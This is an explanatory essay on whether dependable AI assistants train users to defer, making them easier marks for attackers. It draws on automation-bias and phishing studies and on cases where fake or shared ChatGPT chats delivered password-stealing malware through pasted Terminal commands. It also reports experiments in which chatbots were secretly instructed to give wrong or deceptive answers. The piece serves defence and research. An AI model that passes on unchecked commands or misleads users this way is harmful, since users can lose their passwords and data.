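# How helpful assistants train users into exploitable habits of deference

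## The claim and its four steps

Many people ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok why a printer will not connect, how to recover a deleted file, or what is filling up a hard disk. The answer is usually a short list of steps, often with a line of text to copy, and it usually works. Some security specialists worry that people who get used to following such steps may stop checking them, and that attackers may then fool them more easily with harmful instructions written in the same form.

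Suppose a Mac owner is short of disk space. An assistant suggests clearing some temporary files and gives a command for Terminal, the Mac's program for running typed commands. The command works. Over the following months the owner brings the assistant one small problem after another and follows the steps each time, and nothing goes wrong. Then the disk fills up again. This time the owner types the question into Google and clicks an advertisement at the top of the results, which leads to a page written by an attacker. The page looks much like the assistant's usual answers, with numbered steps, a few reassurances and a command to copy. The owner pastes the command into Terminal and enters the Mac's password when prompted, which installs a program that steals passwords.

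The end of this story is close to real events. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, by the security company Huntress, traces a December 2025 infection to a person who searched for "Clear disk space on macOS", opened a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results and ran the command in it. The page was a shared chat, which is a conversation that a user has published on the assistant's own website. *How online search and AI can install malware* (Eclectic Light Company, 2025) describes reaching the same kind of page through a sponsored Google result. The beginning is a supposition. Huntress did not report how often the victim had used an assistant before, or whether they had ever checked its answers, and the claim is mostly about those earlier months.

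Chapman University came close to stating the whole claim in *When AI Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), a warning to its campus about these attacks. The university explained that staff who regularly use AI tools come to find them familiar and safe, and added, "Attackers rely on that comfort." It called the growing habit of copying commands from search results and AI chats a bigger risk than the particular malware, but offered no evidence that the habit exists or that assistants produced it.

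Set out as an argument, the claim has four steps:

1. Dependable help reduces checking. People whose assistant is nearly always right look less closely at what it tells them to do.
2. Not checking becomes a habit. They no longer decide, each time, whether a check is worth making.
3. The habit carries over to other sources. They treat instructions in the same form in the same way, even when somebody else wrote them.
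4. An attacker supplies the cue. Somebody writes harmful instructions in that form and gets them in front of the right people.

For the claim to be true, all four steps must be true, and any one could be false even if the others hold. If each step independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. The attacks can succeed even if the claim is false, however. A person may paste a harmful command the first time they see one, so a long list of victims is not in itself evidence that assistants trained them to defer.

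### The terms

Deference means acting on advice or instructions without checking them. Checking, or verification, means comparing an instruction, or the identity of whoever gave it, with an independent source. For example, a user can verify a command by looking it up in Apple's documentation, but not by asking the assistant that wrote it whether it is safe. Deference is not a fault in itself, and nearly everyone defers to a pharmacist about dosage.

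Overreliance is following advice more than its accuracy in a given case warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of someone else. A person can trust an assistant and still check its answers, or distrust it and follow it anyway because a deadline is close. The paper also separates overreliance, which happens in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people hand over judgment and learning that they could manage themselves. Researchers often use a rougher test for overreliance, which is whether the person accepted a wrong output. This is easy to score, but it also counts reasonable decisions as overreliance, since someone who follows a source that is right 999 times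 in 1,000 will eventually accept a wrong answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to flag, even when contrary evidence is available. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Mosier and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Pasting a bad command because the answer recommends it would be the first kind, and assuming the command is harmless because the answer carries no warning would be the second. The EU's AI Act does not separate automation bias from overreliance. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* describes the bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's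 output.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than one should because it has worked well. Definitions vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, they generally require that a person monitors an automated system, that they monitor it less often than some proper standard, and that failures result. This fits chat assistants only loosely, because the reader of a chat answer is not monitoring a running process, and it is hard to say how often one should check disk-cleaning commands. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

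A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, learned by repetition. Habituation is the weakening of a response as the same stimulus recurs. The Mac owner may have acquired both, so that a copy button now triggers pasting (habit) and a password request no longer causes a pause (habituation). Generalization is the spread of a learned response, or of habituation, to a new stimulus that resembles the old one. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to computer messages and suggests that users may already be habituated to a security warning they have never seen, because it looks like the notifications they dismiss all day. Evidence about ignored warnings is relevant to the claim only by analogy, since pasting a command is an action and ignoring a warning is a failure to act.

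Social engineering is deceiving people into doing something harmful, rather than breaking into a system by technical means. One variety is ClickFix, in which a page persuades the user to copy a command and run it on their own computer. The *User Execution* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques lists the usual disguises: a fix for an error message, or a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from bots. Huntress reserved the name for lures of that sort and said that its disk-space case was not ClickFix, although it fits the broader definition above.

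### Trust, overreliance and habit from the outside

Three people might paste the same disk-cleaning command without reading it, for different reasons. The first has run a hundred such commands from this assistant without trouble and keeps a backup, so a mistake would lose them perhaps an hour. The second has no backup and uses an assistant that gets this kind of job wrong one time in five, but assumes that a computer would not make such a mistake. The third has no view on whether the command is likely to be wrong, and pastes it because it appeared with a copy button beside it. The first case is justified trust, the second is overreliance and the third is habit, but an observer would see the same few keystrokes in each.

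The three people would respond differently to news that their assistant has lately been giving bad commands. The person with the backup no longer has a reason to skip checking and should start. The person who overrated computers may well start too, because the news corrects the mistaken belief. The person with the habit may agree that checking is now wise and still paste commands without doing it. The remedy therefore depends on the cause. Justified trust needs no correcting, and information can correct a mistaken belief, but it does much less against a habit.

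An attacker's page can still catch all three. The person with the backup judges the assistant correctly but is mistaken about who wrote the page, and couldn't have learned that from statistics on the assistant's accuracy. A backup also doesn't protect against stolen passwords. A person can be fully justified in trusting a source and still be vulnerable to anyone who can impersonate it.

### What evidence each step needs

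To show that dependable help reduces checking, researchers need to record what people do. Survey answers about trust are not enough, because how much people say they trust an assistant can differ from how much they rely on it. A good experiment would give some people a reliable assistant and others an unreliable one, then count how often each group opens a second source or tests a suggested command on a copy of the files. How often people agree with the assistant is a poor substitute for that count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Users of a very accurate system can do well by accepting everything, so their high rate of agreement does not show whether they could have spotted a bad answer.

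A fall in checking is not enough to establish a habit, because a sensible person also checks a proven source less. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the classic test from animal research, in which researchers train a response at length, change the outcome so that the response no longer brings anything of value, and see whether it persists. The equivalent for assistants would be to give people good commands for months, make clear to them that the commands have turned bad, and see whether they keep pasting them.

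Theorists disagree about what persistence would mean. In some accounts that Melnikoff and colleagues summarise, people stick to an old response because it is quick and overriding it takes effort, so even habits are partly goal-directed. In another, habits form when separate actions fuse into one, as when a regular tea drinker comes to treat the teabag, the hot water and the cup as a single act of making tea. If copying a command, opening Terminal, pasting and pressing Return fuse in the same way, the user decides once, at the start, and has no natural later moment to look at the command.

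Testing whether the habit carries over requires showing people a new source. The experimenter can vary how closely it resembles the old one, and if the habit generalizes, the response should weaken as the resemblance does. Tiredness could produce the same carelessness, so Vance and colleagues include a comparison image quite unlike anything the participants have been dismissing, which a tired person would also treat carelessly. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) explains that habituation can be specific to the context in which it arose, so the habit may not spread. Attacks also differ in how much spread they require. A shared chat has the assistant's own layout, prose style and web address, so the habit hardly has to generalize. A phone call from a stranger who claims to work in the IT department shares only the general form of a helper giving steps.

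The attackers' part of the chain is the easiest to document, because investigators can recover the page, the command and the malware. But this evidence shows only that somebody followed the instruction, not whether months of using an assistant made them more likely to do so. One test would be whether heavy users of assistants fall for these pages more often than other people of equal technical skill. A better test would randomly assign people to months of dependable help or to none, then show both groups the same harmless imitation of an attack.

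### Three rival explanations

The Mac owner might have pasted the attacker's command for reasons that have little to do with months of good help. Three such explanations are plausible enough that any evidence for the claim has to be weighed against them. All three could be partly true at once, and the claim could be true as well.

People obeyed plausible instructions long before chatbots existed. Scammers promised social-media users a reward for pasting code into their browsers, and the code gave the scammers access to their accounts. In a separate article, *That “Friendly” Prompt is ClickFix*, Huntress blames the web at large for having "trained us to complete odd little rituals" such as picking out the pictures with a bicycle. If that is right, assistants are at most one influence among many, and people who have never used one should be about as easy to fool as people who have.

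Victims may also be trusting a familiar web address and giving little thought to the assistant. Huntress lists five kinds of trust behind the disk-space attack: in the search engine, the platform, the look of the conversation, the plausibility of its content, and the everyday practice of copying commands. The claim covers trust in the look of the conversation and in the practice of copying commands. Trust in the search engine and the platform would have added the same credibility to a page that looked nothing like a chat. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a later case in which attackers published their own customized chatbot, "Plus 5.6", at ChatGPT's genuine address. The chatbot directed people to a bogus CAPTCHA, which gave them a malicious Windows command to run. In that case the address helped persuade users, and the harmful instruction was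 not presented as an assistant's advice. Putting identical chat-style text on an unknown website would help separate the influence of the address from that of the chat format. The two overlap, since some people presumably trust ChatGPT's address because of the help they have had there.

Finally, skipping checks is often a sensible use of time. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the wish to save time or reduce workload can affect reliance, as well as trust. If a check takes several minutes and nearly every command is sound, a person who never checks may come out ahead over the year, even after an occasional loss. On this view, the Mac owner took a reasonable risk that turned out badly, and there was no habit to explain. The two accounts predict different behavior when the stakes or the risks change. People who skip checks for good reasons should start checking once they learn that attackers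 publish fake chats, or when their computer holds a company's payroll. People acting out of habit would carry on much as before.

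## How dependable advice reduces checking

People doing several tasks at once tend to gradually stop checking whatever has been working, because watching it takes time from more pressing tasks. Psychologists who study automation treat this as a large part of complacency. It doesn't require much trust in the machine. A pilot may know that a warning system occasionally misses a fault and still stop looking at it, because the flight path and the fuel keep needing attention.

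The classic demonstration is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people did three tasks at once in four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel manually, and they had to catch any malfunctions in the aircraft's systems that an automated monitoring routine missed. The researchers set the routine to catch a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and to alternate between high and low every ten minutes for the rest.

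Participants detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed the same. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure with either kind of automation, so the failures were easy to see for anyone who was looking.

Participants watched the automated routine less closely when its reliability stayed the same from one ten-minute stretch to the next. The difference between constantly high and constantly low reliability was not statistically significant, but with only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of accuracy. The results suggest that people stop watching once a system becomes predictable, even if it predictably fails often. Neglecting a reliable system may be a sensible use of time, but that hardly justifies neglecting an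 unreliable one, as some participants did.

If the result holds for chat assistants, how carefully users check answers would depend partly on the mix of questions they ask. Someone who only asks about small Mac repairs probably gets answers of similar quality each time, the condition under which participants stopped checking. Someone who also asks about obscure court cases may get both good and bad answers in the same afternoon, which should keep them more alert. This extrapolates from instrument readings to written advice, and the two differ in ways that matter.

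The automation in the 1993 simulation also failed repeatedly, whereas a harmful command might be the only bad one among hundreds. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to that situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed just once. People with other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure than people who only had to monitor, and they were more likely to miss it late in a session than early. These participants knew that catching failures was part of their job, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about disk space aren't thinking about catching failures.

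### Wrong answers from a chatbot

A person reading a chat answer often has nothing else competing for their attention. Even then, people are much worse at catching mistakes than the participants who had only the automation to watch, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation. The likely reason is that checking an answer takes more effort. A person can see at a glance that an instrument reading is wrong, but has to solve a puzzle to check its answer.

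Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people a set of seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

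In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the puzzles, but when they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

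The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to reach alone, and more than half of the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong. Someone who was about to write "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" on the screen has not given up any judgment. The fall in accuracy is a better guide because it counts only right answers that people lost. If those who opened the chat would otherwise have done about as well as everyone else, bad advice lowered their accuracy by roughly 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it, so they lost more than half of the answers they would have got right. The second experiment had similar results. Working without a time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 20.4% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, while participants solved 46.9% when they had no chatbot.

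Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from about 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though roughly half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow bad advice, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

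*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested people on small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, which they had to remember because they couldn't work them out by reasoning. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked the same six questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that written sources on the internet were unlikely to mention, so that Step 3.5 Flash, the model participants could consult, would get almost all of them wrong.

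In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The figures were 44% and 3% in a repeat that used stored copies of the model's answers instead of a live connection that sometimes failed. In the last experiment, the advice appeared beside the question without people having to ask for it, as AI summaries do above search results, and the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. In the conditions without money at stake, people with AI advice got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Average confidence, where the researchers asked about it, was 75.9 out of 100 with the advice and 29.6 without.

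Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know which model they were using, and may reasonably have expected a better one. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other well-known models, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the rest. Someone used to answers of that quality has good reason to accept the model's answer instead of saying "I don't know". The fall in correct answers is harder to explain by good sense alone. People with AI advice attempted more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have set aside an answer they knew, or could have recalled, for the model's. People usually favour their own view over advice from other people. In earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people moved only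 about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when moving halfway would have made them more accurate.

None of these studies directly tests the effect of dependability. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how consistent the automation was and measured the effect on detection. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time and Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost always, so neither group of participants had received dependable help during the experiment. They may already have trusted chatbots after months of good answers elsewhere. They may also have responded to the answer itself. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer might make committing to something seem easier, or that fluent writing might suppress the doubt that normally makes people pause. If fluency is the cause, a first-time user would be about as easy to mislead as a regular one, and the first step of the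 claim would be much weaker for chatbots than for cockpit automation.

### Training and expertise

In the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome this complacency. They said automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects teams as well as individuals.

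A trial of physicians in Pakistan suggests that the conclusion extends to chatbots. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations as ChatGPT had produced them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

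Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because only three of the six recommendations differed between the groups, the drop in scores on those three was probably about twice the average.

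Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The training may have helped a good deal even though the remaining effect was large. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial also doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Help at the moment of decision may achieve more than a course beforehand. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, accuracy ratings shown with the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

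Expert deference is far from total, though. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions in their field before seeing an AI assistant's answer and the sources it had found. The physicians rated whether each source supported the assistant's answer, and they could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

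That is much more resistance than Shaw and Nave saw, perhaps because these physicians knew the subject and had already committed to an answer. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned supportive sources at random, so some wrong answers may have been both more plausible to begin with and easier to find support for. Still, these physicians gave up correct answers after checking them against sources the assistant had chosen.

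### Time, money and feedback

If people accept bad advice to save effort, they should accept more of it when they are in a hurry and less when accuracy is rewarded. Shaw and Nave tested both predictions.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, time pressure seems to have made people worse at the puzzles without making them much more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when the chatbot was available, and by a similar amount when it wasn't. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they found that people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to end up with another wrong one.

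Their third experiment gave participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. People who consulted the chatbot now rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% against 88%, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

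The difference matters because everyday computer use offers much less feedback of this kind. Someone who pastes a command that steals passwords may see nothing go wrong, and so have no reason to trust the next command less.

In their last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues tested payments without feedback. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The researchers explained the payments once, at the start, in Study 2, and with every question in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, they also displayed the AI advice automatically. The table shows the average share of each kind of response.

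| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know", no money | "I don't know", money | Correct, no money | Correct, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Money made people with access to AI more accurate in all three experiments, though they remained less accurate than people who had no AI. Where asking for advice was optional, money also led them to ask for it less. In Study 3, the average fell from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5. The researchers had predicted that money would encourage people to say "I don't know", but less so when they had AI advice. But where money had an effect on these responses, it was about the same size with AI advice as without.

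The payments also allow a rough estimate of what participants believed. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, giving it earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is more than zero whenever *p* is above one half. Someone who thought the AI was right more often than not should therefore have answered every time, which is close to what participants did, and it cost them money. Based on the averages in Study 4, participants with AI advice lost about 6.5 cents per question, while those without it lost less than one cent.

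Marcoccia and colleagues compare their result with an older finding that people rely less on automated aids when they are held accountable for accuracy. Both findings suggest that deference is partly a choice about where to put effort. A fixed habit should not change much in response to a 10-cent payment. A lot of deference remained after the payments, which could reflect habit, a mistaken belief about the AI, or the small size of the payment.

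### What a single session leaves out

None of the chatbot experiments followed the same people long enough to see whether they deferred more as they kept using an assistant. Shaw and Nave call their results a "snapshot" and ask whether trust grows or shrinks with experience. In the 1993 simulation, attention did fade during use, but over minutes and among people supervising a machine. There is much less research on changes over months of use.

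High deference in a single session also doesn't show whether people learned to defer by using AI. Participants in 2025 and 2026 had probably used chatbots before, and months of good answers might have taught them not to check. Or they might have deferred just as much the first time they used one, in which case long use would add little. Shaw and Nave's link between trust in AI and following bad advice doesn't settle this, because people can come to trust AI through advertising or temperament as well as experience.

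Most of these experiments also did not measure how often people consulted an independent source. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so they could check an answer only by thinking the puzzle through again. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the films. The physicians in Pakistan could use conventional references, but their scores measured only the quality of their diagnoses, so a physician who checked and was still misled would look the same as one who never checked.

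Participants lost only a few cents or some marks on a test by following the wrong answers, and nobody had to run anything on their own computer. Experiments with deliberately harmful advice come closer to what an attacker does. People may well be more careful when they have more to lose, as participants were when they could earn 10 cents, but those participants knew that money was at stake. Someone pasting a command to free up disk space gets no warning that it could let an attacker steal their passwords.

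## Whether repeated use turns trust into habit

Like the chatbot experiments described above, most research on AI-assisted decisions covers only single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. A few studies have surveyed users repeatedly over months and found that they used assistants more and described themselves as somewhat more dependent. Hardly any of these studies recorded whether users checked the answers.

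### How the habit would form

Psychologists usually describe habit formation as a loop in which a person encounters a cue, responds to it and gets a reward. After many repetitions in the same surroundings, the person comes to associate the cue with the response, until the cue alone triggers the response. By then the reward matters less, so a habit can outlast the reason for it. For example, people who move the kitchen bin keep carrying rubbish to the old corner for days.

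Much about chat assistants suits habit formation. The cue hardly varies, because answers appear in the same window, with the same numbered steps and a copy button beside each command. The response takes a few keystrokes, and the reward comes within seconds, when the error message disappears or the disk has space again. Checking brings no comparable reward. Someone who spends a minute looking up a command and finds it sound learns that they could have skipped the check. After fifty such checks, even a careful person might stop checking.

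It is less clear that people repeat the response often enough. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026) suggest that around a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults use AI every day. But a daily user may mostly draft emails and run a command only twice a year, probably too rarely to form a habit. The commands also differ each time, so the form of the answer would have to trigger the habit. Programmers who paste commands all day repeat the response far more often, though they are also better able to understand what they paste.

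People can get into the habit of asking an assistant about every problem without also acting on its answers unchecked. Someone could ask ChatGPT about everything and still look up each command before running it. Most of the long-term evidence is about how much people turn to assistants and how they feel about them, so it is only indirect evidence of whether they check the answers.

### Surveys over months

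Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults three times between June 2024 and August 2025. Each time, participants answered five questions about their dependence on AI, for a total score between 5 and 20. The average rose from 6.01 to 6.33 after about five weeks, and to 6.87 after another year. The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, and the average stayed near the bottom of the scale. Scores rose for 41% of participants and stayed the same or fell for the rest.

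All of these findings are self-reported. Answers about over-reliance were among those that rose in the final year, but nobody recorded whether participants had stopped checking anything. The final survey also asked whether people often opened an assistant without meaning to, which is close to the everyday idea of a habit. That question was one of ten on a scale of problematic use. The average score on the scale was 1.62 out of 5, and nearly a quarter of participants disagreed with every item.

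As participants' dependence scores rose, their positive attitudes toward AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. They seem to have grown more indifferent to AI while depending on it slightly more. That fits a tool becoming routine better than it fits growing trust, although other explanations are possible. AI systems changed a great deal during the year, and Suh and colleagues could not separate the effects of those changes from changes in the participants.

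The participants had come from an earlier experiment, which provides a rough test of whether repeated use itself makes people dependent. For five weeks in 2024, researchers had some of them talk to an assistant for at least ten minutes a day about stress, personal struggles and similar matters, while the others used AI as usual. A year later, the average dependence score was 7.06 in the first group and 6.58 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But five weeks of talking about feelings is a poor model of following technical instructions, and the comparison group was also using AI.

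Dependence scales may also fail to detect habitual deference. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent on AI did not score as dependent on existing scales. Those scales borrow heavily from addiction research, whereas participants described dependence in terms of chronic use, efficiency and handing over tasks. Someone who has stopped checking commands has no reason to report distress or loss of control, so they could defer a great deal and still score low.

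In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about checking. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the last. The table shows the share who felt able to check whether a solution was correct.

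| Type of problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100.0% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Confidence ended lower than it began in every row, but few people answered. For complex problems, the fall from 65.0% to 59.1% is a change from 13 of 20 people to 13 of 22. The drop on difficult problems is larger, from about 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22. Some respondents left between surveys and others joined, which could explain the drop, and Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests.

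Losing confidence also does not necessarily mean checking less. A person who doubts their ability to check an answer might take more care over it, ask a colleague or give up. Some of the other replies suggest more care. The share who said they tackled hard problems by thinking, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT rose from 14.3% to 39.1%. The share who went straight from thinking to ChatGPT peaked at 25.7% in the second survey and fell to 8.7% in the third. Searching first gives people something to compare ChatGPT's answer with, though it is not a check on that answer. These replies are also self-reports, and the researchers scored only accuracy on four mathematics problems, which does not show whether anyone checked.

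Participants in *Tailored to you* rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, and they volunteered more information about themselves as they came to feel closer to it. Studies of professionals are more mixed. As de Jong reports, Kahr and colleagues found that logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system more over time even though they knew it was imperfect. That could be complacency, or it could be good judgment if the experts had learned where the system tended to fail and were saving their attention for those cases.

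Suh and colleagues cite two other studies that followed professionals for about a year. In one, Ehsan and colleagues found that early gains in performance among cancer specialists could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. In the other, Kobiella and colleagues returned to a group of knowledge workers and found that they had moved from experimenting with AI to using it more selectively. A specialist who loses expertise becomes worse at checking AI output, even if they still try. They would be as exposed as someone who defers out of habit, but reminders to check would help them less.

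### What people were seen to do

Records of actual behavior cover much shorter periods. In the experiment reported in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos and could watch the relevant segment, ask an AI assistant, or do both. From the first round to the third, the number of participants who only watched the segment fell by 10% for short videos and 6% for long ones. The number who only asked the assistant rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones.

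This is the clearest measured shift away from an original source, and it took only three rounds. A habit would normally take longer to form, so participants had probably noticed that asking was quicker. Participants whose assistant gave deceptive answers were more likely to ask it and then go back to the video to check. They did this 15.7% of the time for short videos and 13.8% for long ones, compared with 7.9% and 9.9% for participants whose assistant was helpful. Although checking after asking was uncommon in both groups, participants did respond to the quality of the advice, which people acting purely from habit should not have done.

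Other measurements show that few people check AI answers or their sources, but not that people used to check more. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several assistants hovered over or clicked on the sources beside an answer less than 25% of the time. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, where users hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Surveys suggest the same pattern, though they are weaker evidence. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and another by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it.

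Experience can also make users more cautious. In the survey reported in *Alignment Debt* (2025), people who had encountered more kinds of problems with AI tools also reported more cross-checking. The cause could run either way, since people who check more will find more problems.

In *MagicCopy*, Vaithilingam, Ramos and colleagues (2026) watched 16 people use a tool that relies on OpenAI's GPT-4o to reformat data as it moves between programs, for instance from a web page into a spreadsheet. All 16 compared the results with the original data, including the nine who used generative AI almost daily. If regular use generally stopped people checking, some of those nine should have stopped. Six participants said that past experience with AI tools had shaped their trust in this one, and one of them planned to double-check because such tools were "not always perfect".

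The conditions favored checking, though. Each session lasted an hour, and participants thought aloud while a researcher watched. They could compare the result with the original table, which took seconds when the table was small. Ten participants said that verifying larger or more complicated results would take significant effort, and one said of big datasets, "I cannot look through every single row." Most people likewise cannot tell by looking whether a Terminal command is right.

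*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbot users check answers out of habit, however much they trust them. The MagicCopy participants might have been doing this. In many older experiments on reliance, people had no practical way to check a recommendation before deciding, whereas a chatbot user can look something up in another tab. If checking can become routine, months of use might strengthen the habit in some people and weaken it in others, and a survey average would hide both changes.

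### Email habits and phishing

Checking email is an older example of a daily routine that attackers exploit. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link, open a file or reply. *SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of 45 studies of who falls for phishing, explains that people who check their email often develop a routine that saves effort on each message. In a study it cites by Williams and Polage, habitual email users were more likely to respond to messages than to ignore them, though the review rates that study's sample as small.

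Some email habits protect people. Zhuo and colleagues describe a security expert who hovered the mouse over every link in an email to see where it really led, whether or not the message looked suspicious. A well-made fake gives the reader no reason to be suspicious, so this habit can work where vigilance fails. The equivalent for a Mac user might be to look up every command in Apple's documentation before pasting it, though that takes much longer than hovering over a link.

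Heavy use alone does not determine which kind of habit a person acquires. Researchers have suspected that people who receive a lot of email pay less attention to each message and so fall for more phishing. Two studies in the review support this, but a third found that people with more email were less susceptible. The reviewers rated the samples in the two supporting studies as small for their type and the sample in the third as large.

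In *Falling for Phishing* (Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar, 2021), 19 students at the University of Adelaide played a man called Martin and said what they were thinking as they went through 12 emails in his inbox. The researchers identified individual habits as one of eleven influences on the students' responses. They also found that students sometimes responded to an email in a way that did not match their own judgment of whether it was legitimate. If the same is true of commands, persuading people that a command might be harmful will not always stop them from running it.

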